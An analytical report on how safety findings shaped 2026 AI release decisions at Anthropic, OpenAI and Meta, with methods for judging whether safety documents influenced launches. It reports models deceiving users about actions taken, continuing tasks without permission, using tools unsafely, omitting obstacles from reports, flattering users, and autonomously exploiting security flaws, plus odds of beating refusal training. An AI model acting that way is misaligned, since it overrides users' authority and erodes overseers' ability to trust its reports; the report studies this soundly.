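OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, turned this into a proposal on 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's essay came out. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* describes its two principles. Developers would limit how far AI systems may surpass human abilities, and could raise the limits as safety methods improved. They would also have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each capability threshold. The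 first threshold would depend mainly on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. OpenAI cited its September pause as a reason for common standards, because it had stopped without knowing whether its competitors would take similar precautions. Amodei's essay proposes a legal duty to assess risks before training, and also calls for blocking the training of models that pass certain thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match.

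OpenAI wants to measure capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives each correct next word or word fragment a probability of 1 in 8, its perplexity is 8, and lower numbers are better. When the probabilities vary, perplexity is calculated from their average on a logarithmic scale:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities the model gave to the n fragments that actually came next.

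Before paying for a training run, developers could estimate whether the model would cross a perplexity threshold. Perplexity measures prediction error, which is what developers can forecast best from small models. A threshold based on skill at cyberattacks is much harder to apply in advance, because staff usually have to wait for a model they can test.

Perplexity also has serious weaknesses, some of which Pachocki acknowledges. Scores from different companies are hard to compare, partly because companies divide text into fragments differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well. One company divides the passage into 1,000 fragments and gets a perplexity of 8. The other divides it into 1,500 smaller fragments, each easier to guess, and gets a perplexity of 4, so its model looks far more capable. Companies could avoid this by measuring error per letter on the same text.

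Perplexity also misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning, as Pachocki admits in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that relays coverage by TechCrunch. Much of that improvement comes from RL. A limit based on perplexity alone could therefore stop an overly ambitious pre-training run but allow an RL run that made an existing model much more dangerous, so OpenAI wants to use other evaluations as well.

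InfoCom also reports that OpenAI published its models' perplexity scores over time, but calculated them with internal code, so outsiders can't verify the scores. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would have. Without enforcement, a developer that expected its next model to cross a threshold could start the run anyway and argue later that its safeguards had been good enough.

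## Which release decisions have safety findings changed?

A safety finding can lead a developer to cancel a release, delay it, limit who may use the model and for what, or keep the release plan and reword the documents that describe it. The first three cost the developer sales, while rewording costs very little and leaves the launch unchanged.

The clearest public examples of safety findings changing release plans are five decisions from 2026: two by Anthropic, two by OpenAI and one by Meta. In two older cases, involving GPT-4 and GPT-4o, a company went ahead without a review or despite a warning.

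### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic does not seem to have announced a launch date for Claude Mythos Preview, so outsiders have to infer what the company had planned. It normally sells its new models to the general public. Its *System Card* (2026) for the model says this was the first time Anthropic had published such a card without selling the model to the general public.

Anthropic staff began using an early version of the model on 24 February 2026. In tests, the model found previously unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and exploited them without human help. Anthropic announced on 7 April that, because of these results, it would give the model only to a few partners that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work. The finding therefore probably dates from the six weeks between those dates.

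Anthropic released Fable 5, a Mythos-level model, to the public on 9 June. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards are meant to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology. Anthropic also launched Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards lifted, for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. For most customers, the finding delayed the release and led to limits on the model's use.

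The length of the delay is uncertain. According to Constantin (2026), in *“I take responsibility”*, Amodei puts it at four months, which is close to the 105 days between 24 February and 9 June. But in February Anthropic had only an early version of the model, which it would probably not have sold even if the model had been harmless. If the model would otherwise have launched on 7 April, the delay was 63 days.

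Anthropic states in a footnote to the system card that the decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, under which it had concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. The test results seem to have influenced the decision, but the policy didn't require it. Anthropic could have sold the model immediately without breaking or changing its rules.

The main rival explanation is cost. *AI 162 visions of mythos* reports that Anthropic said the model was "very expensive" to run and that it was making the model more efficient before any general release. A chip shortage would also have reduced the revenue lost by waiting. Suppose all the developer's chips are busy, and each earns $10 an hour running an older model but would earn $12 running the new one. Holding back the new model then loses the developer only $2 an hour per chip.

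Cost could therefore explain part of the delay, but it doesn't explain why Fable 5 blocks hacking requests. A company that was only short of chips could charge a high price or ration usage instead. In April, Anthropic also said it would first test new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model, according to a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. That would be an odd plan if cost were the only obstacle.

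### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI was preparing Astra for release when it concluded in early August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyberattack capabilities. It had not announced a launch date. Over the next few weeks it gathered stronger evidence. In one expert-led test, Astra built an attack that let it run commands on a computer as soon as the browser opened a file. In another test, which used 20 recently disclosed flaws, it found and exploited two others that nobody had reported. On 1 September OpenAI rated the model Critical.

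By then OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release. When it launched the model in September, it limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and planned to give more defenders access later. It also trained Astra to refuse more requests. In tests with prompts designed to get around the rules, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. New monitors could pause a customer's task if the model seemed to be exceeding its authority, and OpenAI warned that the monitors would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

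As with Mythos, the release was delayed and then limited, but this time the framework did require stronger safeguards. OpenAI announced the Critical rating in the same post as its judgement that the safeguards were good enough for release. That could look like ratifying a decision it had already made, but OpenAI had been working on them for at least 25 days, so it may have waited to announce the rating until the safeguards were ready. Outsiders can't tell which results would have made it wait longer.

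The break-in at Hugging Face in July is another possible cause of the delay. OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that moving to stricter security caused "great cost and delays" to its research. It stopped its riskiest research jobs immediately after the break-in, before it had the finding about Astra. It began monitoring all use of Astra with tools only after the finding. So the break-in and the finding probably both contributed to the delay, while the limits on Astra's cyber features came mainly from the finding.

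Those limits matter less if users can easily get around them. A user who could make ten independent attempts, each with an 8.5% chance of getting past Astra's refusals, would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. The real figure should be lower because OpenAI also filters conversations and watches for suspicious accounts, but similar attempts may exploit the same weakness repeatedly. In *AI #173*, thezvi argues that filters can't cleanly separate attack from defence, so a developer that wants to stop people getting around them would have to remove much of a model's ability to code. The post was about Fable, but the same problem applies to Astra.

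### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to follow Astra quickly with GPT-6.1 Astra. On 28 September, less than a month after launching Astra, it said it would not release the new model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and on telling users what it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

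According to the *Wall Street Journal*, as quoted by thezvi, researchers had raised the problems during internal testing: GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor about which actions it had taken, continued with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe.

This is the only clear cancellation among the five. KBC, Kenya's public broadcaster, called it a rare case of a major developer pulling a release over safety. But OpenAI hopes to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning and for later versions of GPT-6. It cancelled the product but kept much of the value of the money spent on it, so the decision was easier than abandoning a $500 million training run.

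The finding was also about quality. Sam Altman called the decision part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. Customers don't want an assistant that falsely reports finishing a job. According to Jain, a model that keeps going when it meets an obstacle is less lazy but may be more likely to overstep its authority. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, so OpenAI still gave up something that customers would have valued.

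Still, the case is weak evidence about what OpenAI would do if a dangerous model were plainly a better product. OpenAI also gave up fairly little by skipping the release, since it was already selling a flagship model only a few weeks old.

### Muse and Anthropic's release pause

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September 2026 that the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). He mentioned the delay while suggesting that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, and it helped his argument as an example of a company restraining itself.

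To judge how much the finding mattered, an outsider would need to know what it was and when Meta originally planned to launch. Without that information, an outsider can't tell whether the delay was due to a serious danger, an ordinary security bug or a model that wasn't yet good enough to sell. Zuckerberg's statement is evidence of a delay, but only weak evidence of its cause.

Anthropic's second case has a clearer safety finding, though the date of the decision is uncertain. Amodei wrote on 30 November that the company had "recently" paused the general release of new frontier models and pushed back some launches because its misuse classifiers, which detect and block dangerous requests, were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Johnson (2026) quotes the passage in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. This pause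 is separate from the delay in pre-training. Amodei also said that Anthropic had limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while testing continued.

The finding is easier to act on because it concerned the safeguards rather than a new ability in one model. Anthropic can improve the classifiers and then resume launches. It may have found the problem through its new internal system for testing its weapons filters, but this is a guess.

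The scope of the pause is also unclear. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post on techtrenches.dev. Either Anthropic made the finding after that date, or it doesn't count these updates as new frontier models. If it doesn't count them, customers may notice little difference for a while.

Anthropic was also far enough ahead to wait. In September thezvi had suggested that it hold back new Opus and Mythos models until about the end of the year, unless a rival caught up, because it had a clear lead and the pace of releases was exhausting. Anthropic may have paused partly for these reasons. A pause by the market leader doesn't show that a company in second place would do the same.

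### Two launches that went ahead

In late 2022 Microsoft tested a version of its Bing search engine in India. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve major releases of OpenAI's models. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the *New York Times* that the test used GPT-4 and that Microsoft ran it without the board's approval (Kevin Roose, *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a ‘Reckless’ Race for Dominance*, June 2024). Microsoft at first denied that the test used GPT-4 and later confirmed that it did.

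In this case, the review that might have produced a safety finding had not taken place, so there was no finding to override. According to Kokotajlo, the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop a wider release. Microsoft may have thought that a limited test didn't need approval, or the two companies may have misunderstood each other. Either way, the board couldn't change the test because it didn't know about it. The plan stayed the same, and the public didn't find out for about a year and a half.

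In April 2025, OpenAI had a warning before it released a routine update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. Some expert testers said the new version's behaviour felt slightly off, but the results of automated evaluations and trials with a small number of users looked good. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them too readily. It released the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later, after people complained that ChatGPT was praising almost anything they wrote.

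OpenAI described this in a post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), and called the launch the wrong decision. The trials measured whether users liked the answers, and people often like flattery, so a larger trial would probably have made the update look even better. It is still understandable that executives trusted the numbers over a few people's unease, which was vague, and somebody will feel uneasy about most updates.

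OpenAI's evaluations didn't cover the problem, so there was no failed test to ignore, and the testers who noticed it had no measurements to support their concern. The company promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block future launches even when the metrics looked good. Seventeen months later it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over behaviour, this time with test results showing the problem. The promise may have contributed to that decision, but the test results probably made it much easier.

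### Publicity and legal risk

Some critics think withholding the models was mostly advertising. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, argued after the public release of Fable 5 that Anthropic had added some guardrails and "played the media like a fiddle". In *The revenge of Claude Mythos* he compares the episode with OpenAI's 2019 announcement that its model GPT-2 was too dangerous to release in full. Amodei and several others who later founded Anthropic worked on that announcement. The blog techtrenches.dev adds that Anthropic's warnings in 2026 repeatedly came around the time of a product launch or a step towards its stock-market listing, though its author admits that he can't prove the timing was deliberate.

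With so many launches, some of this would happen by chance. The pattern would be more convincing if Anthropic's warnings came closer in time to these events than its other announcements did.

The loss from waiting is better evidence. Amodei says that holding back Mythos probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". That is his own estimate, and the chip shortage example shows how the loss could be smaller than it sounds. But two months is still a long time to delay a model for publicity that Anthropic could have had by releasing it with a frightening system card. Publicity more plausibly explains how loudly Anthropic announced the decision than why it made the decision.

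Amodei probably wouldn't deny wanting the attention. In the second part of his essay, he describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company adopts a responsible practice and its rivals copy it to compete for staff and customers. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them to Anthropic. The strategy can work only if people hear about the practice, so publicity doesn't show that the safety reason was false. But the strategy does give Anthropic a motive to exaggerate its sacrifices.

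Anthropic's shares rose on 30 November. The index company MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes at the end of that day, as techtrenches.dev points out, so funds that track those indexes had to buy it. The rise therefore doesn't show that investors were rewarding the publicity.

Legal risk explains OpenAI's decision better than Anthropic's. On the day OpenAI announced it was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, Florida's attorney general asked a court for an emergency order to halt ChatGPT's development. OpenAI was already under scrutiny over the Hugging Face break-in. If it had released a model it knew tended to exceed its authority, and the model had then broken into a customer's system, OpenAI's own test results would have been damaging evidence.

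But a company worried only about lawsuits would have had good reason to drop the model quietly. OpenAI instead let its head of safety systems tell a newspaper that the model was deceptive, which opponents could quote in court. Legal and safety motives also overlap. If executives withhold a dangerous model because they expect to be sued over the harm, the safety finding has still changed the release decision by showing them what that harm might cost.

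A safety finding can be genuine without being what decided a release, and some of the real reasons may never become public. In October, replying to a critic, Amodei listed several costly decisions, including the delay of Mythos, and acknowledged that people could suggest an ulterior motive for each. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi doesn't think any of them was a scheme, but does think that legitimate considerations, some not obvious to outsiders, left Anthropic little choice in several cases.

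### What companies announce and what leaks out

The table compares the effect of each decision with how the public learned about it.

| Model | Effect on the release | How the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Delayed, then a similar model released with limits | Anthropic announced it |
| GPT-6 Astra | Delayed, then released with limits | OpenAI announced it |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled | OpenAI told a newspaper |
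| Muse | Delayed | Zuckerberg mentioned it |
| Anthropic's new frontier models | Delayed | Amodei announced it |
| GPT-4 in Bing | None | A former OpenAI employee told a newspaper |
| GPT-4o update | None before launch; withdrawn within days | Users noticed the behaviour, then OpenAI explained |

Delays are the most common effect in this small group, and limits often follow them. This makes sense because a delay gives the developer time to build filters that let it sell most of the product. Cancellation is rare, and even with GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI expects to reuse the underlying model.

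The last column also shows why these cases are a poor sample. The companies disclosed all five changes themselves, but in the two launches that went ahead, the first public sign of trouble came from an outsider or a former employee. A company can use a change of plan to present itself as careful, whereas an overridden warning is embarrassing and may help people sue. Overridden warnings will therefore usually stay secret unless something goes visibly wrong or somebody leaks them.

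Suppose that in one year safety findings change 20 launches, and executives override warnings about another 20. If companies announce half of the changes and leaks reveal a tenth of the overrides, the public hears about 10 changes and two overrides. Safety findings would then seem to change the launch in five out of six cases, when they do so in only half.

Companies can also choose which details of a disclosed case to include. A company can describe a frightening test result at length and omit that it would have delayed the release anyway because its servers weren't ready. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, points to Amodei's admission in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that although Anthropic's model cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

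The public record also leaves out many useful changes. If a tester finds a weak filter and an engineer fixes it the next day, the company doesn't announce the fix. If executives read an early result and choose a later launch date before announcing any date, outsiders never see a delay. Small changes like these are easy to make, so they may well be the most common way findings affect a release.

When a safety finding changes only the wording of a document, the effect is almost invisible because it looks like ordinary editing. A tester might object to a launch and get a franker paragraph in the system card instead, and readers would see only the final paragraph. The nearest public example is Claude Opus 4. Obsolete noticed that Anthropic changed the text of its commitments shortly before releasing the model. No known finding prompted those edits, and outsiders could spot them only because Anthropic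 publishes old versions of its policy, whereas developers don't usually publish drafts of system cards.

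## How can an outsider tell whether a document shaped a decision?

An outsider can see what a developer did but not what it would have done without the document. The practical approach is to work out what traces the document would leave if it shaped the decision and what traces it would leave if it were a formality, then look for the ones that distinguish the two. A journalist can do some of this with public sources, but an auditor or a court with access to e-mails and drafts can do much more.

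### Putting events in order

In *Understanding Process Tracing*, a guide for political scientists, Collier (2011) suggests starting with a timeline. A timeline of an AI launch should cover testing, the internal report, the decision and publication, and anything that shows when the company committed to launching, such as invitations, server bookings and contracts with launch customers. For GPT-4o, for example, the launch party invitations were better evidence of the order of events than anything in the system card.

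If executives made a decision before staff finished a document, the finished document can't have shaped it. Comparing dates this way gives a firmer answer than the other methods, but only about the finished text. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, dated 7 April 2026, describes the model's limited release as already decided, so the finished card can't have caused the limits. The cyberattack tests it reports could have, because staff had been using the model since February. Anthropic also writes that it will use the findings to inform the release of future Claude models, so the card may precede those decisions.

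An outsider should therefore check when the findings were shared as well as when the document was finished. If a tester e-mails the main result on 9 March and executives decide on 12 March, the result could have influenced them even though the final report came out on 17 March. An early date proves less than a late one, because the conclusion may have been fixed in advance. In the Utah highway case, the engineering firm had promised its conclusion by contract before it did the study.

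### Comparing versions

Web archives such as the Wayback Machine keep dated copies of public pages, so anyone can compare a safety policy with its earlier versions. The comparison shows which words changed but only roughly when. Suppose the copies from 3 March and 20 March differ, and a worrying test result arrived on 10 March. The company may have changed the policy before or after it saw the result.

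Many changes to a document have nothing to do with the decision it concerns. Anthropic corrected the Mythos card the day after publishing it. It removed a quotation that had come from a different model, and updated its account of findings by an outside group, Eleos AI Research, to match the latest version of the group's report. Neither correction affected who could use Mythos.

Old release plans would be much more useful than old policies, though usually only insiders have them. Suppose a plan of 1 March offers a model to every customer. On 9 March testers find that the model can break into well-defended computers, and the plan of 12 March offers the full model to 50 security firms and a version without hacking skills to everyone else. The change followed the finding and addressed that particular danger. If the company had only delayed the launch by three weeks, the finding would be one of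 many possible explanations.

A decision can closely match a document's recommendations even if the document didn't shape it. For example, a manager who expects reviewers to cut something from a launch plan may ask for more than she wants. The revised plan then looks more careful than the first, but it is the launch she intended from the start.

### Reading for signs of an open choice

A document written for a real decision usually describes more than one option and the drawbacks of each. An outsider can also check which options the decision rules allow. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one company's framework 75% for its go/no-go procedure and recommends more detail on who decides and when. The framework gives leaders three choices after a risk assessment: request more testing or information, require more safeguards, or approve the release. A reviewer who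 worked only from that list could delay a model but not reject it, although the company promises elsewhere to stop development if it can't reduce a critical risk.

A team that has already made its decision can pad the list of alternatives with options that nobody would want, so the reader should check whether a sensible executive could have picked one of the rejected options.

Conditions in a plan are better evidence that it shaped a decision, but only after someone enforces them. Suppose a developer promises to launch a model only if its monitors catch at least 95% of staged attacks. That promise is little evidence until the monitors catch, say, 93% and the developer delays the launch. If they catch 99%, outsiders can't tell whether the developer would have delayed the launch after a worse result.

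Recorded dissent can show that people argued before the decision. But if the rules require a dissent, as OpenAI's guidelines for training runs do, its existence is no evidence that it influenced the decision, because the file would contain one either way. The training team's reply is better evidence. If the team shortened its run or added a monitor because of the dissent, the dissent had an effect. If the team answered every point and changed nothing, the objections may have been weak or the reply may have been a formality.

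It also matters what reviewers are allowed to object to. In its alignment risk update for Mythos Preview, Anthropic says that internal and external reviewers will see the passages it removed from the public version and comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. This is a useful check on what Anthropic tells the public, but a reviewer could approve every redaction and still think the company should not have used the model.

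Authors are more believable when they report results against their own interest. Anthropic wrote in the Mythos card that the risk from misaligned models was very low but higher than before. It was also less confident in its conclusion about automated AI research than it had been for any earlier model. These admissions are evidence of candour, but they don't show that the card influenced the decision to limit the release, since Anthropic gives the model's hacking skills, not these findings, as the main reason for that decision.

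None of these methods works well for a company's internal use of a model, because outsiders often have no document to read. Ziosi and colleagues note that companies have become more open about external releases, but outsiders know far less about how they decide to let their own staff use a model.

### When did the developer choose the pass mark?

A developer that sets its pass mark after seeing the result can choose one that the result meets, especially if there are several ways to score the test. Suppose a dangerous model has a 20% chance of passing a test by luck, and staff can score it in five ways. If they name the official method beforehand, the model passes 20% of the time. If they may choose afterwards, and the five scores are independent, it passes at least one of them 67% of the time:

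1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67

Five ways of scoring the same answers wouldn't be fully independent, so the real figure would be lower, but still above 20%.

An outsider can check that a limit came before the test if the developer published it or put it in a tamper-evident record beforehand. Even then, the developer may have seen results from an earlier checkpoint. If that version scored 22% on a test of dangerous skills, a 30% limit for the final version was only technically set in advance. The limit may also be so loose that no likely model would exceed it. Ziosi and colleagues complain that developers often leave out a safety margin to allow for tests that underestimate a model's abilities or safeguards that users get around.

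Sometimes a team has good reason to change a test's pass mark, for instance because it finds that the test counts harmless translations as hate speech. It can then report the result under both the old and new pass marks and explain the change, so that readers can judge the explanation.

### Four tests from political science

Process tracing is a method for explaining a single event, such as why a government went to war, by looking for evidence that fits one explanation better than its rivals. Political scientists sort this evidence into four kinds of test. A "straw in the wind" test slightly changes the odds that an explanation is right. A "hoop" test rules out an explanation that fails it, but passing proves little. A "smoking gun" test strongly supports an explanation that passes, but failing means little because a correct explanation often leaves no such evidence. A "doubly decisive" test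 confirms one explanation and rules out the others.

In *Process Tracing with Bayes*, Bennett (2014) turns these into probabilities. A researcher needs three numbers: how likely the explanation seemed beforehand, how likely the evidence would be if the explanation were true, and how likely if it were false. The table applies this to AI, starting from even odds that a safety report influenced a launch. The probabilities for the smoking gun are Bennett's, and the others are illustrative.

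| Test | Evidence | Chance of seeing it if the report had influence | Chance if it had none | Odds of influence if seen | Odds if not seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | The launch post mentions safety findings | 60% | 50% | 55% | 44% |
| Hoop | Executives had the findings before they committed to the launch | 98% | 60% | 62% | 5% |
| Smoking gun | A dated e-mail in which the chief executive narrows the launch and cites the report | 20% | 5% | 80% | 46% |
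| Doubly decisive | Executives follow a costly launch plan that they had tied to a bad score in advance | 95% | 5% | 95% | 5% |

For the last test, suppose executives sign two launch plans before a model is evaluated, one for a wide launch if it scores below 30 and one for a launch to a few customers if it scores higher. The model scores 34. If they restrict the launch, the score almost certainly mattered, and if they launch widely, it almost certainly didn't. A score of 20 would have told an outsider nothing, because the executives would have launched widely whether or not the score mattered. Such tests are rare partly because they require an inconvenient result.

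The same evidence can belong to different tests, depending on what else the researcher knows. Collier illustrates this with a Sherlock Holmes story in which a horse trainer is found dead with a surgical knife on him. If such knives are extremely unusual, the knife is a smoking gun that shows he meant to injure the horse, but if they are only somewhat unusual, it is a straw in the wind. Similarly, the chief executive's e-mail is very weak evidence at a company where lawyers tell executives to cite the safety report in every launch e-mail.

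Bennett points out that evidence can fit an explanation and still count against it, if it fits a rival explanation better. Suppose every member of a safety committee signs the approval within the same ten minutes. That might happen in 10% of serious reviews, because members settled their differences beforehand, and in 40% of empty ones. Signatures this close together would lower the probability that the review was serious from 50% to 20%.

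Holmes solves his case by ruling out two suspects and concluding, with the help of some weaker clues, that the horse killed its trainer. An outsider could likewise try to rule out other explanations for a delayed release, such as a chip shortage, a lawyer's warning or a disappointing product, until only the safety report remains. This works only if the list is complete and no two explanations can be true together. In a 2019 addendum, Collier points to work by the political scientist Sherry Zaks on rival explanations that can be true together. For example, a developer may have too few chips and get a frightening test result in the same week. If the shortage alone would have caused the same three-week delay, the report did not influence the delay, even if everyone read it and agreed with it. The report may still be the reason the model was released with a filter on hacking requests.

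### How much does one changed plan prove?

Suppose an outsider thinks there is an even chance that safety documents matter at a company. Where they do matter, the outsider expects a documented change of plan in 50% of launches. Where they don't, the figure is 10%, because companies sometimes change a plan for other reasons and then cite safety. The outsider now sees one such change. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, the chance that documents matter is:

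(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.25 / 0.30 = 83%

In a hypothetical set of 100 launches, 50 are at companies where documents matter and 50 are at companies where they don't. Plans change in 25 of the first 50 launches and in five of the other 50, so 25 of the 30 changes come from companies where documents matter. Seeing no change would lower the chance that a company is of this kind from 50% to 36%.

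The answer is only as reliable as the estimates. If companies where documents don't matter still changed 25% of their plans and cited safety, the 83% would fall to 67%. Bennett admits that social scientists usually have to guess such numbers. He suggests using them to check whether a conclusion is consistent with the evidence behind it. Someone who starts at even odds and ends up 95% sure that the document mattered must believe the evidence was 19 times as likely if it mattered as if it didn't. A press release is unlikely to be such strong evidence.

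Companies also affect the answer by choosing what outsiders see. If every company announced a random half of its changed plans, the figure would stay at 83%, because both groups would shrink equally. The figure changes when a company picks the best of its many launches to publicize.

Suppose an AI company has had ten launches, documents mattered in all of them or in none, and the company announces a changed plan if it has one. If each plan had a 50% chance of changing where documents matter and a 10% chance where they don't, the chance of at least one change in ten launches is 99.9% in the first case and 65% in the second. The announcement is therefore much weaker evidence that documents matter than a change in a launch the outsider picked at random.

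| What the outsider learns | Chance that documents matter |
|---|---|
| One launch, picked at random, had a documented change | 83% |
| The company announces one change and keeps the other nine launches private | 61% |
| All ten launches are public, and only one had a change | 2% |

All three rows include the same changed plan. In the last row, that one changed plan is evidence against influence, because a company whose documents shape its decisions should have had about five.

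It is also easy to count the same evidence twice. Three articles describe GPT-6.1 Astra's deceptive behaviour in tests: Rai's (2026) *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* and Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. All three rely on the same *Wall Street Journal* report, so a reader who has seen one learns little about the cause of the decision from the other two. Two independent pieces of evidence as strong as the changed plan would raise the probability from 50% to 96%. If the second is a copy of the first, the probability rises only to 83%.

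### What if the reviewers never refuse?

Critics sometimes ask how often a safety committee says no. If it has approved everything, they conclude that it is a rubber stamp.

A short record can't support that. Suppose a committee has reviewed 20 proposals and refused none. The highest refusal rate compatible with this at 95% confidence is the rate p at which 20 approvals in a row would happen 5% of the time:

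(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.14

The committee could therefore refuse about one proposal in seven over the long run and have had an unusual run so far. It could also be a good committee that receives few proposals it should refuse. If 3% of proposals deserve refusal and the reviewers catch every one, they have a 54% chance of refusing none of the first 20. After 100 reviews without a refusal, the upper limit on the refusal rate drops to about 3%. These figures assume that the proposals are independent, which they aren't if many are versions of the same project.

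The count also depends on which decisions are treated as refusals. Reviewers who think a launch is unsafe will often send it back for a better filter and approve it a month later. An official tally might record only the approval, even though the review changed the launch. Outsiders should ask for the number of proposals that reviewers returned or approved with new conditions, as well as the number they rejected.

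An outsider first has to know that the record is complete. TASO's *Process tracing briefing*, written for people who evaluate British education programmes, illustrates this with an example from Bennett and a co-author. If you feel in your pocket for coins and find none, there are probably none, because you can search the whole pocket. An auditor who has read every committee decision and found no refusals can likewise conclude that there were probably none, but a journalist who has found none in the news can't, because companies seldom announce them.

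### If people fear the review

The strongest objection to counting refusals is that a good review committee may have nothing to refuse. If researchers know that the committee will reject a dangerous training run, they will fix the plan or drop it before proposing it. The more they fear rejection, the fewer refusals there will be, and a committee that deterred every dangerous proposal would have the same record as one that approved everything it saw.

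A committee that never refuses a plan may still influence what gets submitted. People don't usually submit a plan that they expect their bosses to reject, and staff who prepare a safety case have to look for holes in it before anyone else does. But a defender of the committee can use this argument to explain any record, by taking many refusals as proof that the review is strict and a lack of refusals as proof that staff fear it. The TASO briefing usefully advises that anyone who changes a hypothesis to fit awkward evidence should work out what else the new version predicts and check it, especially if the change is large.

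Deterrence makes several predictions. Suppose that before a company introduced its review, researchers started 30 jobs a month, and six of them gave a model open access to the internet. The company then requires approval for every job. Nobody is refused in the following month, but the other records could look like any of these:

| Jobs submitted | With open internet access | What happened to the other six | Likely explanation |
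|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 6 | – | Rubber stamp |
| 30 | 0 | – | Researchers made their plans safer |
| 24 | 0 | Researchers dropped them | Deterrence |
| 24 | 0 | They ran under another label, without review | Evasion |

The last two rows have identical committee records. To tell them apart, an auditor would have to look at what ran on the company's computers, because a committee's files cover only the work that people sent to it.

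Drafts would also help. If the review deters people, we would expect some proposals to become safer between the first draft and the submitted one, and some researchers to say in dated messages that they are changing or dropping a plan because it wouldn't pass. We would also expect some to have asked the reviewers for advice before submitting. Staff may tell an interviewer that the committee keeps them honest, but this is weak evidence, since people say it about most committees their employer is proud of.

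A change of reviewer offers a better test. If a lenient reviewer replaces a strict one, proposals should become riskier over the next few months. If they don't, fear of the strict reviewer probably wasn't what kept them safe. An auditor can also compare jobs just above the size that requires review with jobs just below it. Similar precautions in both groups would suggest that the review adds little, unless researchers follow its standards out of habit. An unusually large number of jobs just below the threshold would suggest that researchers are avoiding review.

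Finally, a company can test its reviewers with deliberately flawed proposals, much as it tests monitors with staged break-outs. If the reviewers approve all five flawed proposals in a test, the company can be 95% confident that they catch fewer than 45% of such flaws. Fear of the reviewers might still deter researchers at first, but that effect would probably fade as staff notice that the review never sends anything back.

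### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is a useful case for these methods because OpenAI released a successor, and outsiders can use its tests to re-examine the standard that blocked the first model. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after announcing that it had shelved GPT-6.1.

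There is fairly good evidence that test results changed OpenAI's plan. The company had planned an October launch but found that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. The *Wall Street Journal*'s report did not identify the evaluations, according to the Free Press Journal. OpenAI then dropped the launch a day before its annual developer conference, where it would presumably have liked to show a new model.

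The September pause on OpenAI's most capable models doesn't explain the cancellation well, although it could have disrupted an October launch by itself. Mint reports that the model whose behaviour caused the pause wasn't GPT-6.1. The pause on training also ended on 1 October, and OpenAI still didn't release GPT-6.1. The possibility that OpenAI already expected GPT-6.2 to be a better product is harder to rule out. OpenAI advertised GPT-6.2 as more efficient on difficult tasks, and the company would have lost little by skipping a model that would be out of date in seven weeks. The date when work on GPT-6.2 began isn't public.

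Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI held GPT-6.1 and its successor to the same standard, because there is no published pass mark. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 partly because of how it reported its work to users. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the successor behaved much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". Leaving out an obstacle may be less serious than misreporting an action, so the successor could have met the standard that GPT-6.1 failed, but OpenAI could also have relaxed the standard.

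| Method | What the public record shows | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|
| Dates (hoop test) | Results came before the planned launch; date of the decision unknown | Passes, so influence is possible |
| Versions of the plan | An October launch became no launch; internal drafts unknown | Fairly strong |
| Alternatives considered | Unknown, including whether OpenAI considered a limited release | Unknown |
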